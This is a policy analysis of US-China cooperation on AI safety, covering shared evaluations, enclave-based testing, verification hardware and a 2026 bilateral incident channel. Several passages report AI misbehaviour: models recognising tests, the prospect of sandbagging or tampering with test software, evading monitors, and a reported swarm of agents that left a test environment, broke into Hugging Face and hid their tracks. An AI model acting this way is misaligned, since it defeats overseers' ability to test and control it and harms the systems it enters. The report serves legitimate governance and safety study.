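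Protocols are written procedures and standards. They might specify how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to release, or how a company should protect its weights from theft. They get the lowest rating on every risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If companies are neglecting those methods, a common rule could help without revealing anything new. States can still manipulate how standards are set. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies have promoted international telecommunications standards that favour them, which China can then impose on foreign companies, though the researchers consider such cases exceptional.

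The infrastructure rivals could share ranges from testing software such as Inspect to computing centres. A shared centre would let countries split the cost of large experiments and might make it easier to see what a partner was doing. But it would be much riskier to share than testing software, because its chips would work as well for weapons research as for safety research.

Evaluations vary just as much. Two governments can compare tests for biased or false answers without revealing any military knowledge, whereas a good test of cyberattack skills contains a lot of such knowledge. A single rating for the whole area therefore doesn't much help an official decide whether to share a particular test.

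The Singapore Consensus takes up Bucknall and colleagues' idea of "areas of mutual interest" and compares it to the way Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. But it supports sharing evaluations more strongly than they do. It describes better tests for dangerous abilities as a shared global interest and says that improving them may be critical within months. The two positions are compatible, since Bucknall and colleagues rate only the risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) starts from shared interests instead, and looks for common concerns in more than 40 policy and company documents.

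### What a biology test gives away

Suppose an American AI developer has a private test of laboratory skills in virology, and its new model scores 72 percent. The developer wants to warn its Chinese counterparts that models are becoming dangerous. It could share the score, the method, the questions or the full results.

The score is easy to share but hard to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that a score depends on the model and on how testers prompt it, choose the questions and mark the answers. This matters even more for reassuring results. Suppose the Chinese think there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and hear that a test didn't find it. If the test detects the skill in 95 percent of the models that have it, and never in others, they should lower their estimate to about 5 percent. If it detects the skill in only 20 percent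 of the models that have it, they should lower their estimate only to about 44 percent.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) argues that even a warning without a score can reveal a laboratory's progress to a rival, as a high score can. In the paper's model, a laboratory can publish proof that it has found a danger, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. The warning contains no technical details, but advanced laboratories find dangers more often, so the rival learns something about the sender's progress. Advanced laboratories also lose more if the rival speeds up, so they are more likely to keep quiet.

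In an invented example, 60 percent of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and a rival benefits from speeding up only if there is at least a 40 percent chance that a warning came from one of them. With one choice of costs, advanced laboratories publish about 7 percent of their findings and the others publish 15 percent. Advanced laboratories then send 40 percent of the warnings, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a subsidy makes publishing 50 percent more rewarding, the number of warnings also rises by 50 percent, but the rival now speeds up after 75 percent of them. The share from advanced laboratories stays at 40 percent, so someone who looked only at the warnings wouldn't notice that the race had become faster.

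Haotian Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped defenders repair the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence of such an effect in mathematics. OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

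In the model, adding a confidential channel to public warnings makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. The channel might help less between states, because a government could pass a confidential warning on to its own companies.

Some of the method behind chemical and biological tests is safe to share. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that developers should report about these tests, including the number of questions, how answers are marked and how human experts scored. In one of its examples, a developer declares before testing that a score below 60 percent, the level of people with a science degree but no special training, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill. A higher score would only be a reason to test further, so by that rule 72 percent would be a reason for concern but wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous.

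The sensitive part of the method is how the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar choice about what developers tell outside testers. A cautious developer might reveal only the model's standing instructions and the tools it can use, while one that cared more about accuracy might also explain the design of the software around the model. The standing instructions alone can show whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because its developer had told it to refuse.

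If the Americans shared their test questions, the Chinese could use them to test their own models, which the Americans might well want. But questions about weapons can reveal which steps experts find difficult. Sharing questions can also spoil the test, since a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

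Some tests have more dangerous questions than others. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses nearly 4,000 harmless questions on biology, chemistry and computer security in place of direct questions about weapons. The 279-question Virology Capabilities Test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses part of that test, along with another about pathogens that experts selected because they could be used in weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) includes a task about constructing a new biological agent, and its participants had to agree not to share the questions.

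The full test results are the most dangerous to share, because a correct answer to a question about modifying a pathogen amounts to instructions. McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer can publish part of a question and its answer. Their sample question asks how to enhance a pathogen, but they black out the pathogen's name and the characteristic to enhance, and they cut about 600 words of laboratory steps from the answer. They keep a note that the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test. A reader can still see what kind of skill the test measures.

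The developer would show the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would add a statement to the published report. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes something similar for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Under that proposal, evidence checked by a confidential panel could support a qualified claim. Restricted evidence in the lowest tier could appear as background, but not as grounds for saying that a model was safe to release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses letting developers remove sensitive details from outside testers' reports, but not findings that merely make the developers look bad.

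So the American laboratory could share its score, the safe parts of its method and a redacted question, and keep the rest. The Chinese would then know roughly what the model could do and why the Americans were worried, but they couldn't check what they were told. They would have little reason to trust a statement from an American institute. An institute in a third country, such as Singapore, might be more acceptable to both sides.

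### Testing a model without seeing it

Testers can run an open-weight model in private, but to test a closed model, they normally have to send their questions to its developer, who can read them. The developer would rarely agree to hand over the weights instead, least of all to a rival country.

Trask and colleagues get around this with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A test takes several steps:

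1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
2. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
3. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may stay hidden if the enclave can confirm that those parts can't send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

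In 2024 some of the same researchers tried an earlier version with GPT-2, a small, old model, and five rows of test data. The 2026 team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety test that covers hazards including cyberattacks and biological threats. They also ran a test with Singapore's AI safety institute, which supplied private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The team believes this was the first time anyone had kept both a company's advanced model and another organisation's test secret in this way.

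*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives another reason to keep test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or to behave safely only on the test.

The method still requires trust. To break the protection, the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip would have to work together. In the 2026 test, Google supplied the model, ran the computers and provided the service that checked the enclave's signature. Some of the code was proprietary, so the testers couldn't inspect all of it. They accepted this, but a Chinese government tester might not. The chips came from Intel and Nvidia, so every company the testers had to trust was American. An American testing a Chinese model on Chinese chips would have the same problem.

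*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for rivals to check a data centre without a chip that both trust. Devices on every cable record a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves. An inspector can later pick some fingerprints and demand the matching data, which a separate facility checks without revealing it. The operator can't substitute other data, because the fingerprint wouldn't match. The researchers have designed the device and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

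*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another technique, which would settle disputes about what a model produced. Suppose two parties have the same model but disagree about its answer to a question. Each commits to a record of its calculation. They compare the records at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they differ, and so on until they reach a single step that a referee can check. A calculation with a billion steps would take about 30 rounds. Both parties need the whole model, so the technique suits open-weight models better than closed ones.

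Verification tools that rival governments would rely on will probably take years to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a data centre both sides could trust would take one to six years, and says it is uncertain whether its checks would defeat a determined cheat. It suggests that using staff with little outside contact could partly make up for insecure chips if governments had the political will. Neither side is likely to rely on a tool that only the other has built, which is a reason to do this research jointly, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend.

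### Whether the ratings hold for agents

Much of this work assumes a model that answers questions. Some of the paper's ratings are therefore less reliable for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

Sharing an evaluation is riskier when it tests AI agents. An agent's score depends heavily on its tools and the software around it, so the Singapore Consensus recommends that testers report these in detail. But a rival could use the same details to make its own agents better at cyberattacks. Developers also need realistic practice tasks with automatic marking to train agents by trial and error, so a government should treat such tasks as more sensitive than the general software that runs them.

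Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus describes how Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found that the output of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often mentioned being tested. Apollo concluded that its results couldn't be reliable evidence of how the model would behave outside tests. This is another reason to keep test questions secret, but also a reason to share ways of detecting when a model recognizes a test. If a Chinese laboratory released a dangerous agent because it had behaved well in tests, the agent could harm Americans too.

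The lowest rating for protocols made sense because protocols record common knowledge, but less is commonly known about agents. The Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. Some of these principles are well established, but rules for many agents working together still need research, so countries that wrote those rules jointly would have to share new findings.

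Agents are also harder to verify, because an enclave can confirm only which software is running inside it, and an agent does much of its work on other people's websites and computers. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its own test software, because the software's fingerprint would change. That would make tests more secure, but it wouldn't show what the agent does once customers are using it.

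Systems that monitor AI and intervene when something goes wrong may now be one of the better subjects for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues thought that testing these systems carried less risk than testing the models themselves, and agents have made the systems more important. If a Chinese company's monitor stops an agent from attacking outside computers, it also protects Americans, without making the agent more capable. Testers would have to collect ways of evading the monitor, but they could share those selectively, as they could the answers to a biology test.

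## The US-China channel for AI incidents

When an AI agent attacks computers in another country, the government there will want to know who sent it, but there may be no answer in the first hours. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such cases. When their leaders met again in November, neither government had announced that the channel was open or published rules for using it.

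### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them at a summit the previous November. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round. But when Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

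Trump returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026, on the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. Lim and Kok report that he and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI but left it informal. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, welcomed the visit for bringing AI into more pragmatic strategic talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists run from Stanford University, expresses more doubt that the new channels will lead to much.

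Relations were tense during preparations for the next summit. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was about to negotiate for the United States, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

On 20 September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters that the world's two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Bessent and He kept chip export controls out of the conversation,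 and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

After Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its new working groups might help keep disputes from escalating.

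Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also described a direct channel that either country could use to promptly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the text the Treasury released.

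Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific economies. They held hands and briefly hugged but left their disputes over AI chips unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### What each side announced

The two governments published separate accounts of the September summit. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists the AI agreement seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes the relevant sentences from both. The table adds what Bessent and Xi said in November.

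| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents"; Bessent added that it would be direct, prompt and for serious cases | For "AI incidents" |
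| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of good practices | Not mentioned in the September summary |
| Human control | Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

The difference in names could cause trouble. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so in practice the two channels are probably one. But read literally, the American version might cover only systems far beyond today's, while the Chinese version might cover a crash involving a self-driving taxi. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

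Testing models before release matters for this channel because a tester who finds a dangerous ability early can report it before an incident happens. So far, only the American side has publicly put such testing on the agenda.

The agreement on military decisions extends the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would allow armies to let a single drone choose its target. Neither version defines human involvement, which could mean approving every shot or approving a plan the night before.

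The published Chinese wording is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship. According to Xinhua's Russian edition, Xi called for more contact and coordination, for preventing the risks of AI, and for keeping it under human control, but he did not mention weapons in that sentence. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. However, the agreement may discourage governments from using the incident channel, because a weapon that fired without human approval would be a violation as well as an accident, which would give the government responsible a reason to keep quiet.

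The two militaries also plan a memorandum on crisis communication, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says they want to conclude as soon as possible. If an AI system on a warship caused a collision, officers would presumably use the military line, but nobody has explained how it would connect to the incident channel.

### Whether the channel is working

The evidence up to the Shenzhen summit suggests that the channel existed only as an agreement. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent talked about establishing it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. When Bessent went on television to describe what the Shenzhen trip had achieved, he stressed the agreement on military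 decisions.

It is also unclear whether officials held the round of talks due in November. As of 17 November, they had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised round. BigGo Finance's report of "minimum guardrails" agreed in Shenzhen may refer only to the agreement on military decisions.

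Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to address tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, but its article mentions no plans for AI.

### Why earlier lines went unanswered

The United States and China have had direct lines since the 1990s, but these have often failed when needed. In 1998 the two countries agreed to connect their presidents by telephone. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who did not take his call for a week.

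In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing in China, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing by phone. The two defence ministries set up their own phone line in 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call, but the Chinese defence minister declined.

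The problem in each of these cases was political, not technical. Chinese officials usually cannot speak for their government in a crisis until its leaders have settled on a position, which can take days. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. Some Chinese strategists oppose any crisis lines between the two militaries because they think the lines encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China.

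Governments can also let such channels lapse or suspend them. The closest precedent for the AI channel is an agreement that Presidents Obama and Xi made in September 2015, after years of American complaints about Chinese hacking. It set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and a hotline for stalled requests. The ministers met three times before Obama left office. The first Trump administration replaced the talks with a dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in 2017 and then stopped as relations worsened. China has also used its military contacts as a bargaining tool, suspending several in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

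Some calls between the two militaries have succeeded. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. The Chinese general took both calls, and Milley assured him that no attack was coming. Their staffs had arranged the calls in advance, and nothing had yet happened that China wanted to protest.

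The United States and the Soviet Union avoided some of these problems by making contact routine. Operators tested the line between Washington and Moscow every hour with harmless passages of text. Their 1971 agreement on nuclear safeguards required each government to tell the other immediately about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. From 1988, offices in both capitals worked around the clock to exchange notices of missile tests and other scheduled events. Staff were obliged to send these notices and did not need a president's permission.

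Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) draw a similar lesson for AI in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. They wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, just before the White House announced the September agreement, when the summit seemed to have produced no formal result on AI.

The channel may be more likely to succeed as a system for written notices than as another hotline, because a notice can get through even if nobody answers. Jiang could refuse to take Clinton's call, but a duty officer in Beijing can receive a written warning while the leaders are still deciding what to say in public.

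China might receive an American warning about an AI incident and still not believe it. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States explained that its intelligence officers had used outdated maps and mistaken the Chinese embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, but China never accepted this. To warn China about a runaway AI agent, the United States would similarly have to claim that American technology had done serious harm without anyone ordering it to.

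### What the two governments would have to settle

Governments already notify each other about other cross-border dangers. In April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the explosion at its Chernobyl nuclear plant until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the United States and China later joined. The World Health Organization (WHO) has similar rules for disease outbreaks. These systems and a few others show what an AI channel would need.

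| Element | An existing example | Public position on the AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Each party to the nuclear convention names an office that others can reach at any hour | None named |
| Definition of an incident | WHO rules ask four questions, including whether an event is serious and whether it could spread abroad; two "yes" answers require a report | Serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to Bessent |
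| Severity levels | The international scale for nuclear events runs from 1 to 7 | None |
| Deadline | 24 hours after a government has assessed an outbreak | Promptly, according to Bessent |
| Minimum contents | The nuclear convention asks for the time, place, cause and likely course of the accident | None |
| Rules on use | Governments may use a nuclear notice freely unless the sender marks it confidential | None |
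| Link to companies | China gives operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident | None |

It is hard to choose which office in each country should receive alerts. The Treasury has led the American side of the talks, but it doesn't employ the people who would analyse an attack by an AI agent. The State Department has experience handling notices around the clock, and CAISI knows the models. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng is responsible for economic policy, while the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI. If an alert goes to the wrong office, a day could easily pass before it reaches someone who understands it.

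An official who had to decide quickly would also need a clear definition of an incident. Bessent's two descriptions cover different incidents. In September he proposed a system for incidents that could affect national security, and in November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. If a Chinese chatbot helped a criminal in Ohio defraud pensioners on a large scale, the incident might be serious without affecting national security. An American model that copied itself onto a Chinese military network and did nothing else might affect national security without causing a serious incident.

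The effect of a deadline depends on when it starts. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Suppose the US and China adopted the WHO's limit of 24 hours after assessment. If a company took the full 15 days and the state told Washington the same day, everyone could follow the rules and China could still receive its warning 16 days after the company discovered the problem.

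Actual delays have been longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service run by the Australian government. OpenAI said, in EconoTimes and elsewhere, that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. An American ally had to wait three months, so a channel between governments would not by itself get a warning to China any sooner.

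This is why Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers the absence of companies a serious gap. Governments rarely discover an AI incident themselves, because the developer has the records of what its model did and the victim has those of what happened to its computers. Unless the United States requires its developers to tell federal officials quickly, most of what it shares through the channel will be out of date.

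Rules on use would also help with the worry that an honest account of an intrusion may reveal a software flaw that engineers have not yet fixed. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that its intelligence services use them. American officials would hesitate to share more flaws with China, and Chinese officials would have similar fears about the National Security Agency. The two governments could agree to leave unfixed flaws out of the first notice and send them only once a fix was available.

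### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face as an autonomous swarm. The break-in is the best-known AI incident of the year so far and a useful test for the US-China channel. Investigators found that the agents had tried to cover their tracks, according to the Straits Times coverage that Lim and Kok cite.

The channel didn't exist yet. If it had, the United States might not have had to use it. Under the September wording, officials would have had to judge whether the incident could affect Chinese national security. They might reasonably have decided that it couldn't, since the developer and the victim were both American companies. Under the November wording, they would have had to send a notice if they considered the incident serious, because it involved an American model.

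China had an interest in knowing because its leading developers publish their models on Hugging Face. An intruder who could alter the files could harm users in both the US and China. Even if no files had been touched, Chinese developers would have wanted to check theirs.

Hugging Face could see that someone was inside its systems, but not necessarily who. OpenAI could see what its agents had been doing, if it looked. For a warning to reach Chinese companies, one of the two would have had to tell an American agency. The agency would then have had to combine both companies' information, decide that the incident was serious and notify an office in Beijing, which would have had to alert Alibaba, DeepSeek and others. American law doesn't clearly require companies to report such an incident to an agency, and the agreement with China doesn't address alerts from Beijing to Chinese companies.

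A short notice might have stated that an experimental American model had left its test environment and entered the systems of a company that hosts Chinese models, that nobody had ordered it to, that its developer had stopped it, and that developers with files on the company's site should check them. A Chinese company could have acted on this the same day, without learning how the model had got in.

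China would have learned something about American progress even from these four facts. A model that can leave a test and coordinate 700 agents against a real company is advanced, and OpenAI had not released it. This incident report would have been close to a test result, and it might have led China to speed up, as the rival sometimes does in Haotian Ding's model of safety warnings. A confidential notice limits that effect only if the Chinese government keeps the news from its own laboratories, but the purpose of this notice would have been for the government to inform them.

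A fuller notice would have revealed the more awkward fact that the investigators had switched from American models to a Chinese one. An American official might have preferred not to tell Beijing that the safeguards on American models had hindered the defenders, or that a Chinese model had worked. But investigators in China might have benefited from knowing which kind of model could help them, and sharing this would have done the United States little harm beyond embarrassment.

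If the agents had attacked a Chinese company, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders arriving from American computers and hiding their tracks. They would probably have suspected an American intelligence agency. Christopher LaRoche argues in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, cited by EconoTimes, that either country could mistake a technical failure for an attack because the two have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. A warning would have been most useful in the first few hours, when OpenAI itself might not yet have noticed anything wrong.

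Open-weight models make the channel harder to use. Suppose someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and sets it to attack American hospitals. Under Bessent's wording, China should warn the United States, because the incident involves a Chinese model. But neither the Chinese government nor the developer can see what the copy is doing, so the Americans would find out first. It may also be unclear whose model it is, since many people outside China build their own models on Chinese ones.

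For open models, it would make more sense for whichever government first learns of a serious incident to notify the other, wherever the model comes from. An American notice about the hospital attack would come too late to stop it, but Chinese hospitals could prepare for the same attack, and Chinese testers could check part of the account on their own copy of the model. With OpenAI's experimental model, they would have had to rely on the company's account.

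### Whether trust has to come first

Specialists disagree about whether a channel can work between governments that distrust each other this much. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that it can, because the two sides don't need strategic trust as long as they admit that they are vulnerable to the same things. He sees miscalculation as the danger and expects the channel to help most early in a crisis, when named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each government establish the facts and the other's intentions.

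George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, thinks substance "will come only after mutual trust is built". He considers the two sides' agreement to keep talking a success, and would leave harder subjects, such as AI weapons and distillation, to later meetings. He also told Sedensky that a notification mechanism might set a precedent for other countries. But he reports that, in Chinese officials' view, the main obstacle is that America's thinking is "zero sum" and it wants to widen the gap between the two countries.

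The Cold War supports Sun's view, since Washington and Moscow promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents while they had thousands of missiles aimed at each other. The Belgrade case supports Chen's, because the American explanation eventually reached Beijing but convinced almost nobody there. A country seems to need little trust to send a warning but more to believe one. That is a reason to include details the recipient can check, such as when and where an agent was active, which Chinese engineers could compare with their own records. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, similarly suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could obstruct even this.

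Harjani agrees that an alert system would be easy to set up, but he doubts that the two countries will use it effectively. He also expects it to have little effect on the competition, since companies on both sides will still seek an advantage.

Trump has been wary of going further than a notification line. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has resisted almost every other restraint, and may have accepted the notification line because it doesn't slow any laboratory down. His objection would apply more strongly to the exchange of testing practices that Bessent wants, since some testing methods also improve the models.

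The sharpest suspicion comes from China, where state media and commentators argued before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks only because it feared losing the race, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway (Asia Times, 2026). The prediction about controls came true when the Commerce Department announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. American officials see no contradiction between restricting a rival's technology and warning it about accidents, but Chinese officials may. If they treat the incident channel as they treated the military contacts in 2022, they could suspend it in protest at the next round of chip controls.

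The United States has more to gain from the channel than its reluctance suggests. OpenAI has published accounts of several incidents involving its own agents, so China can learn about many American failures without the channel. If Chinese developers disclose less, a notice from Beijing might be Washington's only way to learn about a failure there. For the same reason, Beijing might be slow to send one. A first notice about a minor incident would be a good sign, because it would show that one of the governments had let an official report an embarrassing failure before it became a crisis. Until then, the two governments could follow the example of the Washington-Moscow hotline operators and exchange a test message every day, which would at least confirm that someone is reading the messages.

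## Scientists and companies in contact across the divide

By early December 2026 neither government had reported using the incident channel, but other safety information crosses between the United States and China all the time. Researchers publish it, scientists discuss it at conferences, and occasionally a delegation takes it to a foreign company's office. They don't need an agreement between the two governments, though they must obey both countries' laws.

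### What researchers publish

Leading developers often release a new model with a system card, a document describing how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. Chinese engineers can read the cards from OpenAI and Anthropic as easily as Americans can. Chinese safety research is also growing, mostly at universities. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

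Some of these papers are useful to American developers. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* describes a study of protein-design models by researchers from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton. The researchers collected 429 toxins and viral proteins and tried to make the models reproduce them despite the models' safety filters. The attacks succeeded up to 70 percent of the time.

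The newsletter also covers a safeguard for open-weight models from the South China University of Technology. Its designers train a model to answer dangerous questions with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks how to build a bomb. An attacker who tries to undo this by fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to follow instructions in general, which makes it much less useful. An American company could try the method without contacting its designers.

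Researchers can also test the other country's models and publish the results. In January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, released *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, which also covers Google's Gemini 3 Pro and other models. They found that how safe a model looked depended on the language, the testing method, and whether the model was handling text or images. OpenAI and Google could learn from these results without paying for the tests.

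But companies choose what to publish, and they have little reason to disclose an accident that nobody else noticed. They also have good reason not to describe an attack that still works.

### Scientists' statements and reports

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), organised by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum, bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the first three IDAIS statements, and Geoffrey Hinton signed the second and third. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records four meetings up to 2025.

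| Meeting | A main proposal |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that no AI should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval |
| Venice, 2024 | National safety authorities should report incidents and prepare for emergencies together |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Developers should show that a powerful model is safe before they deploy it |

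Governments have not adopted the red lines as the scientists wrote them. The Venice proposal resembles the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on two years later, but no public evidence shows that the negotiators got the idea from it. The evidence is stronger that the scientists have access to officials. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials around the time of the Shanghai meeting. At a large AI conference in the city that week, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

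More than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on the most important AI safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as scientists from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their Singapore Consensus divided the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Rivals could sign it easily because it didn't commit anyone to do the research or share the results. But the effort continued, and Alibaba and Huawei staff contributed to the 2026 edition.

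Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England requested the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser. The report summarises existing research, so it reveals few secrets, but it gives officials in different countries a shared account of the evidence to start from. In China, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) presented the findings for a governance centre at Fudan. According to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a personal newsletter, China backed the 2026 edition while the United States declined to. If so, American officials may be less inclined to use the report in talks with China.

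### Companies in the room

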